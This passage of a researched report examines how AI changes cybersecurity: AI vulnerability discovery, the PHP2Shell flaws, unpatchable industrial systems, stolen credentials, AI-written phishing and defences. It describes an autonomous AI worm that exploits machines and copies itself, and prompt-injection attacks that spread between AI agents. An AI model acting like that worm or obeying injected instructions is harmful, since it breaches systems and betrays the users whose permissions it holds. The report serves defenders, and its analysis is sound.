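People can't check and repair the flaws as fast as the models find them. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. The company said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. But by then maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported, so the average probably leaves out the slow cases.

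In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Patrick Garrity (2026) of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, examined the records nearly five months after the launch. The dashboard listed 421 patched flaws, but he found only 202 in the detailed ledger. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3 percent that severe. The headline counts of serious flaws are therefore probably too high, though fixing even half of them would be a lot of work. Between Garrity's check and November, the number of reports to maintainers roughly doubled, while the dashboard's count of patches rose by only half.

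In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, on his blog Schneier on Security, Schneier also complains that Anthropic withholds details, and he rejects the claim that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence up to June, partly supports him. In May, twenty-one large organisations published serious flaws at more than three times their 2025 rate, but they were also spending much more on finding them. Mythos found a single minor flaw in curl, a data-transfer program that people had already searched with several AI tools.

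Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model can build an exploit, often for a flaw already described to it. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of three to thirteen months. This means that AI has improved most clearly at turning published patches into attacks. The same ability also helps defenders, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real and spares maintainers from checking false alarms.

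### The PHP flaws of late 2026

About 70 percent of websites run on PHP. Its developers had known since 2024 that PHP could leave half-built data in memory when a request failed, but they saw no way for an attacker to use this. In August 2026, two security companies, Calif and Wiz, separately used AI to help turn the weakness into working attacks. The two resulting flaws, together called PHP2Shell, could let an outsider run code on a server without a password.

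| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 30 July | Calif starts examining PHP with OpenAI's tools |
| 11 August | Calif reports the first flaw |
| 14 August | Calif sends the developers a demonstration attack |
| 17 October | Amazon's decoy servers record attempts to use the flaws |
| 21 October | PHP releases patches |
| 26 October | CISA lists the flaws as exploited |
| 30 October | 29.6 million services still report a vulnerable version |

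The August dates come from Calif's own timeline, as reported in OKDiario's *Escondidos más de una década en el lenguaje* (2026). Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026) gives the dates of the first attempts and of CISA's listing.

Wiz found the PHP flaw by accident. A researcher had asked an AI agent to check whether a WordPress weakness also worked against Drupal, another program for running websites. Eight hours later the agent reported that it didn't, but that PHP itself had a flaw. The researcher first thought this was a mistake. According to UA.News' *AI found a longstanding PHP vulnerability; patch released early*, Wiz's specialists needed several more days to understand and reproduce the flaw.

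Repairing the flaw took much longer than attacking it. The developers received a working attack on 14 August but took 68 days to release a patch, because it required major changes to PHP's core. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the PHP Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors. AI also helped with the repair by testing candidate patches, but people had to agree on a change that wouldn't break other programmers' extensions.

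During those 68 days, security depended on keeping the flaws secret. Amazon doesn't know how whoever made the attempts of 17 October learned of them. Details spread online two days before the planned release, and the developers moved the release forward by a day. Calif then mistakenly published a video showing how its exploit worked. Cloudflare counted tens of thousands of attempts in the first 45 minutes after the announcement and eventually millions.

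Attempted attacks don't always succeed, however. SC Media's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* describes the situation on 26 October. Researchers in Delft had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses, but only 171 of those addresses had moved from probing to sending code meant to take over a server. Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity recorded 35 successful takeovers of decoy servers, which he had configured to be easy to attack. The attack normally has to match the exact version and build of PHP on the target. Dan Guido, who heads Trail of Bits, said his firm had an unreleased exploit that worked reliably on ordinary production servers.

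So a skilled team could build a reliable exploit within days of the patch, but most attackers apparently could not. Entrevue's *PHP Vulnerabilities* (2026) later reported that hackers linked to China had used the flaws to take over 25 servers. Entrevue, a French magazine, gives no source for the claim, so it needs better confirmation. Even if it is true, 25 servers are very few compared with the 29.6 million services that still looked vulnerable. But quiet intrusions could have gone unnoticed, and attackers who gained access in October may still be waiting to use it.

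Patching was slow for more than one reason. About five days after the release, the scanning company Censys found that nearly 75 percent of services on PHP 8.5, the newest version, had the fix, but only about half of those on 8.2 and 8.3 did, according to IT-Administrator's *PHP2Shell*. Some 24 million services ran versions so old that PHP offered no finished update for them. On 23 October, the developers announced a related flaw that affected even fully patched versions.

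Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) raises the objection that the weakness might have stayed harmless if nobody had used AI on it. A Wiz researcher similarly said the bug had not been useful to an attacker, "at least, not a human one". But Calif's researcher says he used only tools that anyone can get. If so, someone with worse intentions could have found the same attack, and the developers would not have had 68 days to prepare.

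### Does discovery favour defenders?

Schneier makes the optimistic case in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (Schneier on Security, April 2026). An attacker can use a flaw until someone fixes it, but a defender who finds it can remove it permanently for everyone. If a program contains a limited number of findable flaws, a thorough search, ideally before release, should eventually leave few for attackers. Daniel expects the same in two or three years, after what he calls "a pretty chaotic period".

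Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Mozilla controls the code, and the browser normally updates itself, so one company could find and fix the flaws and deliver the fixes to most users.

Elsewhere, different people find a flaw, repair it and install the repair. In the PHP case, Calif found the flaw, a handful of part-time developers fixed it, and millions of owners had to install the fix. Schneier accepts that customers install patches late and that large organisations test them first, and he doubts AI will patch flaws as easily as it finds them. He hopes AI could speed up testing by trying each patch on a copy of the customer's system.

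The longer a flaw goes unfixed, the more time an attacker with a similar model also has to find it. Anthropic had 37,966 candidate flaws in November and had reported fewer than a seventh of them. Keeping the rest private protects users only as long as nobody else finds the same flaws. Calif and Wiz found the PHP flaws within weeks of each other, and Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

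Discovering flaws has so far favoured defenders where one organisation can also install the fix, as with browsers and managed hosting, but it favours attackers, at least for now, where installation depends on owners who aren't paying attention. The PHP attackers' poor results suggest that the difficulty of making an exploit work on many different machines has so far prevented the worst outcome, though models are quickly getting better at this.

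The most useful measurement would be the share of machines still unpatched when attackers first have a reliable exploit. Researchers would need to track it each year for a random sample of serious flaws, because famous cases like PHP get unusual attention from both attackers and defenders. If the share rose as AI found more flaws, the extra discoveries would be helping attackers more than defenders, and if it fell, the opposite would be true. Nobody publishes this figure. Decoy servers record when attempts begin, which may be long before an exploit works, and external scans miss machines behind a firewall and patches that can't be detected from outside. Hosting companies and government agencies could come closest by combining their patch records with the dates they first confirmed a successful intrusion through each flaw.

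## Legacy and industrial systems that cannot readily be patched

For some legacy systems, such as hospital scanners, water pumps, air traffic control systems and tax computers, nearly every machine is still unpatched when attackers get a working exploit, and stays unpatched. An attacker who finds a flaw in one of these systems may be able to use it for years.

### Why organisations keep them

An MRI scanner contains an ordinary computer, and the scanner can easily outlast Microsoft's support for the version of Windows on it. The hospital usually can't update that computer itself. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) into the WannaCry attack, suppliers generally managed such equipment, and their support was often poor. A supplier also has to show that a change leaves the scanner safe for patients, and a regulator may have to approve the change. A patch that takes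 minutes to install on an office laptop can therefore take months to reach a scanner, or never reach it.

In a factory or waterworks, the main obstacle to patching is downtime. If a production line earns $50,000 an hour, stopping it for a four-hour update costs $200,000, so the owner puts off the patch until the next planned shutdown. The equipment that controls the line may work for 20 or 30 years, so the owner has little other reason to change it.

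Old office software often stays in use because few people understand it. The US Treasury has two systems, 51 and 59 years old, that use COBOL and assembly language, which fewer and fewer programmers know. *Cloud modernisation isn't about replacing the past*, an essay from the industry body techUK, adds that a stable program may depend on an unsupported database, an undocumented link or one specialist's knowledge. Replacing any of these can break a service that has to keep running.

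### Which systems lack logins or encryption

| Kind of system | Why patches don't arrive | Logins and encryption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old office systems | Maker has ended support, or few people know the code | Usually have logins; encryption may be missing or outdated |
| Medical devices | Only the supplier can update them | Logins vary and staff often share them; scans often travel unencrypted |
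| Network appliances, such as routers | Maker has ended support, or the owner has forgotten the device | Normally have both, but a flaw can bypass them |
| Industrial controllers | Downtime, and working lives of decades | Many older ones have neither |

The controllers in the last row are mostly programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small computers that read sensors and switch pumps, valves and motors. Many use Modbus, a protocol from 1979, when a controller exchanged messages with a few devices over a cable inside one building. A basic Modbus message contains a device address, an instruction and a value. It has no field for a password or signature, so the controller carries out any correctly formed command that reaches it. Neither basic Modbus nor S7comm, the protocol of older Siemens controllers, encrypts commands, so an attacker who can reach such a controller has no encryption to break.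 Newer equipment can use protected protocols, but the owner has to upgrade both ends of the connection.

Old routers have logins and encryption, but they sit directly on the internet, where anyone can try to exploit their known flaws. Russian attackers have targeted routers that no longer receive updates, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware*.

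### What auditors have counted

In March 2024, British government departments reported at least 228 legacy systems. The National Audit Office's *Government cyber resilience* (2025) says departments rated 63 of them red, meaning serious problems were likely and would be damaging. Departments had no fully funded plan to fix 120 of the 228.

The count had risen to 319 by January 2025, with about a quarter rated red, according to Civil Service World's *Departments have underestimated threat posed by cyberattacks, MPs warn*, which summarises a report by Parliament's Public Accounts Committee. The figures come from departments' own assessments, and some of the increase may be due to better reporting, so it doesn't show that the number of old systems grew.

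Since then, the British figures have become less informative. In February 2026, a minister's written answer to Parliament put legacy technology at 28 percent of public sector systems (Murray, *Government Departments*, 2026). But in April another minister said that the government had suspended its reporting on legacy systems in 2025 because of the burden on departments, and couldn't give a full account of which ones it had fixed (Lloyd, *Government Departments*, 2026). The 2024 data also left out the NHS, the police and local councils, according to a summary of official correspondence (Beyond the Vote, *Letter from the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology*, 2026). In October, the government promised that by the end of 2026 it would have a plan for setting up a taskforce (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation*,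 2026).

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked 24 agencies to each name the three systems they most needed to replace. It scored the 69 systems they named on 16 attributes, including age, cost, supplier support and security. GAO's *Agencies Need to Plan for Modernizing Critical Decades-Old Legacy Systems*, published in July 2025, describes the 11 with the worst scores, which were between 23 and 60 years old. Eight used outdated programming languages, four had unsupported hardware or software, and seven had known flaws. The Environmental Protection Agency could remove the flaws in its system only by modernising it.

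GAO's sample doesn't show how common such systems are, because agencies picked their worst cases. A bad score also doesn't mean that an intruder can easily get in, because both governments' ratings mix security with other problems. A 60-year-old payroll program may be expensive to run but hard to reach from outside, while a five-year-old router may be easy to break into. The ratings therefore help identify systems that need replacing, but not which of them an AI could attack now.

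### WannaCry in the NHS

The WannaCry worm reached the NHS on 12 May 2017. The National Audit Office put the damage in England at:

- at least 80 of 236 trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services, of which 34 were infected and locked out of devices and 46 reported disruption without being infected
- 595 GP practices infected
- 6,912 appointments cancelled that officials could identify, and an estimated 19,494 in total
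- at least 139 urgent referrals for possible cancer cancelled
- five hospitals that had to send emergency patients elsewhere

A researcher activated a "kill switch" that evening, which stopped the worm from locking more devices. NHS organisations reported no harm to patients.

Most of the devices that WannaCry infected ran Windows 7, for which a patch existed. Windows XP, which Microsoft had stopped supporting, ran on only about 5 percent of the NHS's computers and equipment. The attack is therefore stronger evidence about slow patching than about equipment that nobody can patch.

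The worm did, however, infect 1,220 pieces of diagnostic equipment, about 1 percent of the total, and trusts disconnected others to protect them. Some MRI scanners had Windows XP built in. Until Microsoft issued an emergency patch after the attack, isolating those scanners from the network was the only way to protect them.

Isolation also disrupted hospitals' work. Some could no longer send scan results to the doctors treating the patients, and staff elsewhere went back to pen and paper. More than half of the affected trusts were not counted as infected. They were disrupted because they shut down or disconnected their own systems, or lost access to systems they shared with infected trusts. Setting up isolation in advance lets a hospital keep the few connections its doctors need, which it would lose by unplugging cables during an attack.

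### What slows an AI down

An AI attacking a website can practise on a free copy of the software. Industrial equipment is harder to practise on because its software is often secret, its manuals are scarce, its protocols are unfamiliar, and a test may require buying the device. Researchers can reset a simulated plant, such as the "Cooling Tower" cyber range, after a mistake, but a failed attack on a real controller may ruin it, which could be enough for an attacker who only wants to cause damage. Some of these obstacles hinder recent models less than they did earlier ones.

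Claude could help hackers develop strategies for attacking controllers that water utilities and other industries use, according to Jones (2026), in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*. Helping with a strategy is much less than carrying out the attack, so this doesn't show that an AI could do the work alone. Fadilpašić (2026), in *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT*, calls the situation "not disastrous just yet". ("OT", operational technology, means the computers that run physical equipment.)

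People already use AI to help attack industrial equipment. On 19 August 2026, the NSA, the FBI, CISA and other US agencies warned that intruders were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens S7 controllers. The intruders found controllers exposed to the internet or poorly separated from other networks. They then combined public programming libraries for industrial equipment with AI-written code, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs*. The resulting tools looked like ordinary monitoring software and could read and change a controller's memory and program. The agencies said AI greatly reduces the time and expertise such attacks need, according to ITPro's *'An evolution in threat actor capabilities'*. The warning describes people using AI to write tools, not an AI choosing and attacking plants by itself.

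An unfamiliar protocol is a much weaker obstacle where public libraries already support it, as they do for Modbus and Siemens protocols. A rare controller with no public documentation is still harder for an AI to attack, but its owner can't count on that staying true for the next 20 years.

An AI that gets into a controller may still need hours to cause serious damage. Suppose a full water tower holds 2,000 cubic metres and the town uses 200 an hour. If the AI stops the pumps, the tower takes ten hours to empty, and an alarm set at half full sounds after five. Staff then have another five hours to restart the pumps by hand, however quickly the AI planned the attack. They would have far less time to respond to an attack on electrical equipment, since opening a circuit breaker can cut off a district's power in a fraction of a second.

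Many dangerous processes also have a separate safety system that shuts them down if, for example, the pressure gets too high. In 2017, intruders at a Saudi petrochemical plant tampered with its safety controllers and accidentally triggered a shutdown, which led to their discovery. Safety systems protect people better than they protect production, because an attacker who only wants to stop the plant could do so by triggering a safety shutdown.

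To cause more than a shutdown, an attacker has to know what each valve and pump does at that site. The US agencies believe the intruders in the Siemens campaign are collecting this knowledge for later attacks. A controller's program contains much of it, and a model that reads code well could help interpret the program even without the plant's manuals. The attacker would still be constrained by physical limits, such as how fast a tank drains, and by mechanical safeguards, such as relief valves.

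A model running in a data centre cannot direct an attack step by step on a network with no outside connection, because it cannot send commands or see their results. Somebody has to carry in either a program that already contains the whole plan or a model small enough to run on the plant's own computers. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, was a program with the whole plan built in. It probably reached the plant on USB sticks, and its makers had to know in detail how the centrifuges worked. The Toronto worm's free model needed only one graphics processor, but control-room computers seldom have a powerful one.

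AI's ability to read old code may help owners more than attackers, since the owner has the code and the attacker usually has to steal it. In a pilot at Britain's environment department, AI tools did nine months of work on old software in four weeks, according to the letter that Beyond the Vote summarises. This is the government's own figure, and it does not measure how many errors the tools made.

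### What can replace a patch

Replacing the equipment removes the old flaws but is slow. In 2019, GAO listed the ten federal systems that most needed modernising, and by February 2025 agencies had finished modernising three. GAO also reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs has tried four times since 2001 to modernise its health records system. The department abandoned the first three attempts, and the fourth had reached six sites by the end of 2024.

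Replacing old systems is also hard to justify by cost savings alone. By June 2025, a federal fund had put about $1.03 billion into 68 modernisation projects, and 11 of them had saved a total of $13.5 million, according to GAO's *Technology Modernization Fund* (2026). Many of the others are expected to save money later. Most old systems will therefore need other protection for years.

The usual substitute for patching is segmentation with a strict allow-list, which blocks every connection except those a device is permitted to use. An MRI scanner might need to reach only the hospital's image archive and the supplier's maintenance service. Such a list would have blocked WannaCry from reaching the scanner from any other computer. An allow-list doesn't have to recognise an attack, so it works just as well against an exploit that an AI has just written.

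The main industrial security standard, ISA/IEC 62443, uses the same idea. It divides a plant into zones and permits only listed communication between them. Scott Reynolds, a former president of the International Society of Automation, says in Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment* that plants following the standard should have little risk from AI built into their own equipment. His reasoning also applies to an intruder outside a zone, but not to one who has taken over a computer that is allowed to communicate with it. For example, anyone who controls an engineer's laptop can send a Modbus controller any command the laptop is allowed to send. Owners can reduce this risk by allowing most computers only to read values, and by requiring someone to turn a physical key on the controller before its program can be changed.

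A one-way gateway is stricter. It typically has a light transmitter on the plant's side of a fibre cable and only a receiver on the other, so readings can leave but no command can come back. A remote AI can't get through it, however capable. But the gateway also blocks the supplier's remote technicians and software updates, so staff carry files in by hand, which reopens the route Stuxnet probably used. A gateway suits a power station that sends readings to head office, but not an unstaffed pumping station that somebody has to control from 50 kilometres away.

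All these barriers fail if there is a forgotten way around them, and the evidence is discouraging. Sean McGurk of the US Department of Homeland Security told Congress in 2011 that in hundreds of assessments of private companies, his teams had never found a control network fully separated from the office network. On average, they found 11 direct connections. The figure is old and comes from testimony rather than a published survey, so today's average could be quite different.

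Attacks in 2026 show that the problem persists, though not how common it is. In July, attackers hit control equipment at 30 community water systems in Minnesota, with signs of Iranian involvement. TechRadar also describes attacks on fuel-tank gauges that were largely reachable from the internet. The August warning about Siemens controllers said that owners may not know their equipment is exposed, because a supplier or contractor set up remote access to it.

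An owner can find some of these connections by scanning its own internet addresses and asking every supplier how its technicians connect. Neither check may reveal a contractor's mobile modem, so somebody also has to inspect the cables on site. The British government's security assessment scheme left out old systems because many of the recommended controls wouldn't apply to them. The National Audit Office found that the government therefore had no detailed picture of how well departments had isolated these systems.

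## Misconfiguration, stolen credentials, suppliers and deceived people

An allow-list protects an old controller only while no intruder controls a computer on the list. Fully patched modern systems have the same weakness. An intruder with no software flaw to exploit can look for a setting that lets outsiders in, a working password, a supplier the organisation trusts or an employee willing to help. With any of these, the system accepts the intruder's access as legitimate, so the intruder can read the decrypted data even though the encryption works normally.

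### Settings that give too much away

If an administrator accidentally makes an encrypted cloud folder public, the service decrypts its files for anyone who requests them. Excessive permissions inside a network can also expose encrypted data. In 2019 an intruder used a badly configured firewall at the American bank Capital One to obtain the permissions of one of the bank's cloud roles, and copied records on about 106 million people. The bank had encrypted the data, but it acknowledged that the intruder's access also allowed decryption.

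Intruders who already have some access rely heavily on such settings. According to the Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, 83 percent of the incidents in Verizon's data in which someone gained higher privileges involved no software vulnerability. The Center publishes recommended settings, so it has a reason to emphasize this, but the figure is Verizon's.

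Small permissions can add up to a large one. Suppose a trainee's account can read a shared folder. A script in the folder contains the password of a backup account, the backup account can edit a nightly job, and the job runs with an administrator's rights. None of these permissions looked dangerous to the person who granted it, but together they let the trainee act as an administrator. If every account leads to five others in this way, there are 125 three-step paths from the trainee's account and 15,625 six-step ones.

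Existing tools map such paths in standard Windows networks. A language model can find links that those tools miss, because it can also read thousands of scripts, manuals and chat messages cheaply. An organisation can run the same search on itself and see every permission from the start, whereas an intruder sees only what the current account can read. But the organisation still has to fix the bad settings it finds. When Verizon tracked weak passwords and wrong permissions in suppliers' cloud accounts, it took almost eight months for half of them to disappear. An attacker who checked once a week would have more than 30 chances to find a typical one.

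### Credentials that work for whoever holds them

Many people use one password for several accounts, so a password stolen from a shop may also open an employer's network. Programmers write keys into source code and then publish the code. GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding such keys, counted about 23.8 million new ones in public code on GitHub in 2024. Seventy percent of the keys it had found in 2022 still worked. Some administrators also store passwords carelessly, and *AI Can Hack Everything?* gives the example of a shared spreadsheet that holds the passwords controlling a whole network.

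A stolen session token can be more useful than a stolen password. A website issues the token after the user has passed every login check, so whoever copies it from the user's browser skips those checks, including any code sent to a phone.

Intruders have long used programs that search files for text formatted like a known type of key. A language model can also interpret ordinary text, such as a note that the backup system has the same password as payroll. It can then try each credential on every machine it can reach, though many failed logins in a row should alert anyone monitoring logins.

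### What the AI worm did with weak settings and passwords

The Toronto-led worm experiment of June 2026 provides the best public measurements of an AI using such weaknesses on its own. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) planted at least one weakness on each of 33 simulated machines, which included Linux and Windows computers and small connected devices. The weaknesses included published flaws, default passwords and wrong settings. In each of 15 runs, the researchers started the worm on one machine, gave it no information about the others and left it alone for seven days.

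On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses, gained administrator access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or 62 percent of the network. Only 44 percent of individual attempts led to administrator access. The others usually failed because the model made a mistake in the attack code it wrote, not because it chose a bad attack. The worm spread anyway because its copies kept retrying difficult machines.

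Averaged over machines, the worm succeeded in 55 percent of attempts against general weaknesses, such as bad settings, and 52 percent against published flaws. The first figure is strong because the worm had no published exploit to adapt and had to work out an attack for each machine. Its weakest results, with success rates of 34 to 49 percent, were in attacks that needed a credential, attacks on websites and attempts to gain higher privileges on Windows. The password for one machine was typically stored on another, which the worm might not have reached yet. The worm's copies shared every password they found, but this would help them much less in an organisation that never used the same password on two machines.

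The experiment was easier for the worm in several ways than a real attack would be. The researchers left the network undivided and undefended, and they wrote the tools the worm used to copy itself. In the main runs, the copies used a shared pool of graphics processors provided by the laboratory. In a separate test, the worm set up its own language model on a captured machine in 22 of 32 attempts. Scientific American reported that the paper had not yet been peer reviewed.

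*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), an outside assessment, treats the worm as better evidence that an AI can adapt than that it can stay hidden, because the researchers did not try to conceal it. It also supports Ivezic's view that ordinary controls, including cancelling stolen credentials, would still stop such a worm from spreading. A practitioner in TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt* argues that a worm would find it harder to spread in real networks than in a laboratory, because real networks have old systems and inconsistent settings. Security tools and missing connections would slow a worm down, but this worm exploited inconsistent settings.

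The worm took about five days to reach half of the network, because the model had to work through hundreds of steps for each target. WannaCry spread around the world in one day. Five days is enough time for an alert security team to intervene, though faster chips and better models will shorten that time. All 15 runs used the same unsegmented network, so they don't measure how much segmentation would have helped.

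### Suppliers with a standing way in

Organisations give suppliers maintenance accounts, install their updates automatically and let the suppliers' online services read company data. An intruder who takes over a supplier gets the same access. In 2020, intruders hid a back door in an update to SolarWinds' network-management software before the company signed it. Up to 18,000 customers installed the update, and their computers accepted it because its signature was valid.

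Stolen tokens can spread an intrusion in the same way. In August 2025, intruders stole tokens belonging to Drift, a chat service that many companies had connected to their customer databases at Salesforce. They used the tokens to copy records from hundreds of companies. They didn't have to break into Salesforce, because it was correctly serving an application that its customers had approved.

Free software packages are also vulnerable because a stranger can become a trusted supplier by doing useful work. Somebody using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years helping to maintain xz, a compression tool included in most Linux systems, and then hid a back door in it. A Microsoft engineer discovered it in March 2024 after noticing that logins were taking half a second too long. A person can keep up only a few false identities at once, whereas an AI could plausibly contribute good code to hundreds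 of projects under different names. Nobody has publicly documented a case of this. Defenders could also have an AI read every change in a package before they install it, which few organisations have the staff to do by hand.

A customer can't fix its suppliers' login security, and many suppliers are slow to do so themselves. Verizon found that only 23 percent of suppliers had completely fixed missing or badly secured multi-factor authentication on their cloud accounts. Multi-factor authentication requires something besides the password to log in, such as a code from a phone.

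### AI-written phishing

A deceived employee still has legitimate permissions. If he types his password into a fake website, whoever runs the site receives it, even if the connection is fully encrypted.

Researchers began measuring AI-written phishing on a large scale in about 2023. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) compares messages written by AI and by people in experiments on roughly 9,000 employees of a large public university. An earlier version, *Large Language Model Lateral Spear Phishing* (2024), found both kinds about equally effective. In one experiment, about 10 percent of recipients entered their login details.

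Those messages were the same for everyone. Spear phishing, in which the attacker tailors each message to its recipient, used to require a person to research every target. *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026, journal version) reports a 2024 trial that automated this research. The tool searched the web for each of 101 volunteers, built a profile and wrote an email. The profiles were accurate in 88 percent of cases. The newest large trial, reported in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), sent emails to 7,741 people as part of a university's security training.

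| Share of recipients who clicked | Heiding and colleagues | Czybik and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generic phishing | 12% | 3.9% |
| Personalised by AI | 54% | 10.0% |
| Personalised by people | 54% | 24.2% |

The low figures are probably more realistic. Heiding's volunteers had signed up to receive what the researchers called targeted marketing emails, so they had reason to expect relevant messages from strangers. The fourth group in that trial received AI messages that a person had improved, and 56 percent clicked. If the four groups were about equal in size, each had some 25 people, so the margin of error on the 54 percent figure is about 20 points either way. That is too wide to show that AI matched the experts.

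In the larger trial, people were clearly better than AI at writing personalised messages. But the AI started with only an email address, read just the first five search results and ran on freely available models that the researchers hadn't tuned for the task. Neither trial used the strongest models of late 2026, so the gap may have narrowed.

For an attacker with many targets, cost matters more than the gap. Czybik and colleagues estimate that writing to all 3,310 people for whom they found public information would cost about $150, or less than 50 cents a click at a click rate of 10 percent. The trial measured only clicks, and a click doesn't necessarily give the attacker a password.

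The value of personalisation depends on how many people can give the attacker what it wants. If the attacker writes to 200 employees and needs one click, even generic messages with a 3.9 percent click rate will almost certainly get it. If only five administrators have the access it needs, and each decides independently, the chance of at least one click is 18 percent with generic messages, 41 percent with AI-personalised ones and 75 percent with messages written by people. AI phishing therefore adds most to the danger for small groups with powerful accounts, who are also the easiest people to equip with better logins.

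Personal details can make a phishing email more convincing, but the wrong ones make people suspicious. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, showed 180 American workers AI-written phishing emails with four levels of detail, from only the workplace to the name of a colleague and a shared project. Each extra level raised the odds that someone would say they'd open the link by 28 percent, so the odds roughly doubled from the lowest level to the highest. Details that were incorrect, or that didn't suit the way the workplace communicates, raised suspicion. The participants knew that every message was phishing, so their answers don't predict real clicks. As messages became more personal, fewer of the people who wouldn't click chose to report them, and more chose to delete them. If this also happens in practice, security teams will have fewer chances to warn other recipients.

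### Why persuading is not the same as phishing

An attacker usually has to hold a conversation to get a password reset from a help desk. The best evidence on how persuasive AI is in conversation comes from a study by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the University of Oxford, first published in June 2026. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 text conversations in which an AI or a person tried to change someone's mind on a political question or get them to donate. The human persuaders included world debating champions and professional fundraisers.

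The AI moved people 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale of agreement than the elite debaters did, and 5.9 points further than the fundraisers did. Participants in the donation experiment could give away any part of a £1 bonus. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, while the fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes and how quickly. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching. An AI calling a help desk has to speak at human speed, so it may be about as persuasive as a skilled person. But it could make a thousand calls at once, in languages the attacker doesn't speak.

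Listeners could hardly tell when they were hearing false claims, since the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the persuader had lied. The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again in September, typically ten months after the political conversations. This fading would limit a propaganda campaign but not a thief, who needs the victim to stay convinced only until a password reset goes through.

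These results do not measure phishing. The participants had agreed to take part in a study, usually talked for about 14 minutes, and broke no rule by giving away part of a bonus. A help-desk worker, by contrast, has a procedure to follow and may be fired for ignoring it. The caller also has to pass as a particular employee, which the persuaders in the study never tried to do. In phishing simulations, Verizon found that lures by phone and text message had a median success rate 40 percent higher than lures by email. That figure is based on only 35 campaigns, but it suggests that live contact is a weak point whether an AI or a person makes it.

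### AI assistants with their users' permissions

An AI assistant that answers email, searches shared files and books travel needs permission to do so, and the easiest way to set one up is to give it the same permissions as its user. The assistant also reads text that strangers wrote, such as incoming emails and web pages, and may follow instructions in that text as if they came from its user. An attacker who succeeds with this technique, known as prompt injection, needs no password because the assistant is already logged in and its requests look like the user's own.

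*AgentWorm* (2026) describes a self-replicating attack that spread on an isolated network between AI agents built with OpenClaw, a publicly available agent program. The paper attributes the spread to design choices that also appear in other agent programs. These programs give text from any source the same trust, act on stored memories without checking them, and let the language model decide whether an action is authorised. Users also install extensions that nobody has audited. Letting the model authorise actions is the most serious of these choices for permissions, because an attacker who misleads the model also gets past the access control.

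Organisations can restrict only the assistants they know about. Verizon reports that 45 percent of employees now regularly use AI on company devices, up from 15 percent a year earlier, and that 67 percent of users do so through non-company accounts. The data they most often send to unapproved services is source code, which may contain keys. Most of this use probably involves ordinary chatbots, which can leak data but can't act on company systems.

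A safer design gives the assistant its own account with access to a few folders, and uses ordinary software, not the model, to block everything else. A person approves payments and messages to outsiders. This is less convenient, and it works badly if the assistant requests approval so often that people approve everything without reading it.

### Defences that close a whole route

Unlike training, passkeys and security keys don't rely on people to recognise phishing, because each login key works only on the genuine site. The user's device creates a separate private key for each website and uses it to sign a new random number at every login. On a fake site, the device finds no key for that address and signs nothing. Even if a message deceives the user, they have no secret to type or read out.

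There is strong evidence that physical security keys protect against phishing. In a 2019 study of account hijacking, Google and two American universities found that codes sent by text message stopped 96 percent of bulk phishing attacks but only 76 percent of targeted ones. Nobody who used only security keys fell victim to targeted phishing. In 2022, similar fake login messages reached employees of Cloudflare and the communications company Twilio. Three Cloudflare employees entered their passwords, but the attackers couldn't log in without the physical keys. At Twilio, the attackers got in and accessed customers' data.

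Attackers can still get around a passkey. Many websites let users fall back on a password, malicious software can steal the session token after a genuine login, and a help desk may register a new key for an impostor. An AI's ability to hold a conversation would matter most in the help-desk case. To protect against persuasive callers, an organisation can block help-desk staff from resetting a login until a manager has confirmed the request through a known phone number or the employee has shown up in person.

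Adoption of phishing-resistant logins is low despite the evidence for them. Okta, which runs logins for many companies, reported that 70 percent of its business users had multi-factor authentication in January 2025, but only about 14 percent used a kind that resists phishing. That share has probably risen since, but it is probably lower at companies that don't pay for a login service.

Short-lived credentials protect against misuse of keys that people leave exposed. If the keys GitGuardian found in 2022 had expired after an hour, none would have worked three years later. Short-lived credentials help much less against an AI that is already inside a machine, because it can use a token within seconds and take the next one when the machine renews it. To stop that, defenders must remove the intruder or tie the token to a key in the machine's hardware so that it doesn't work elsewhere.

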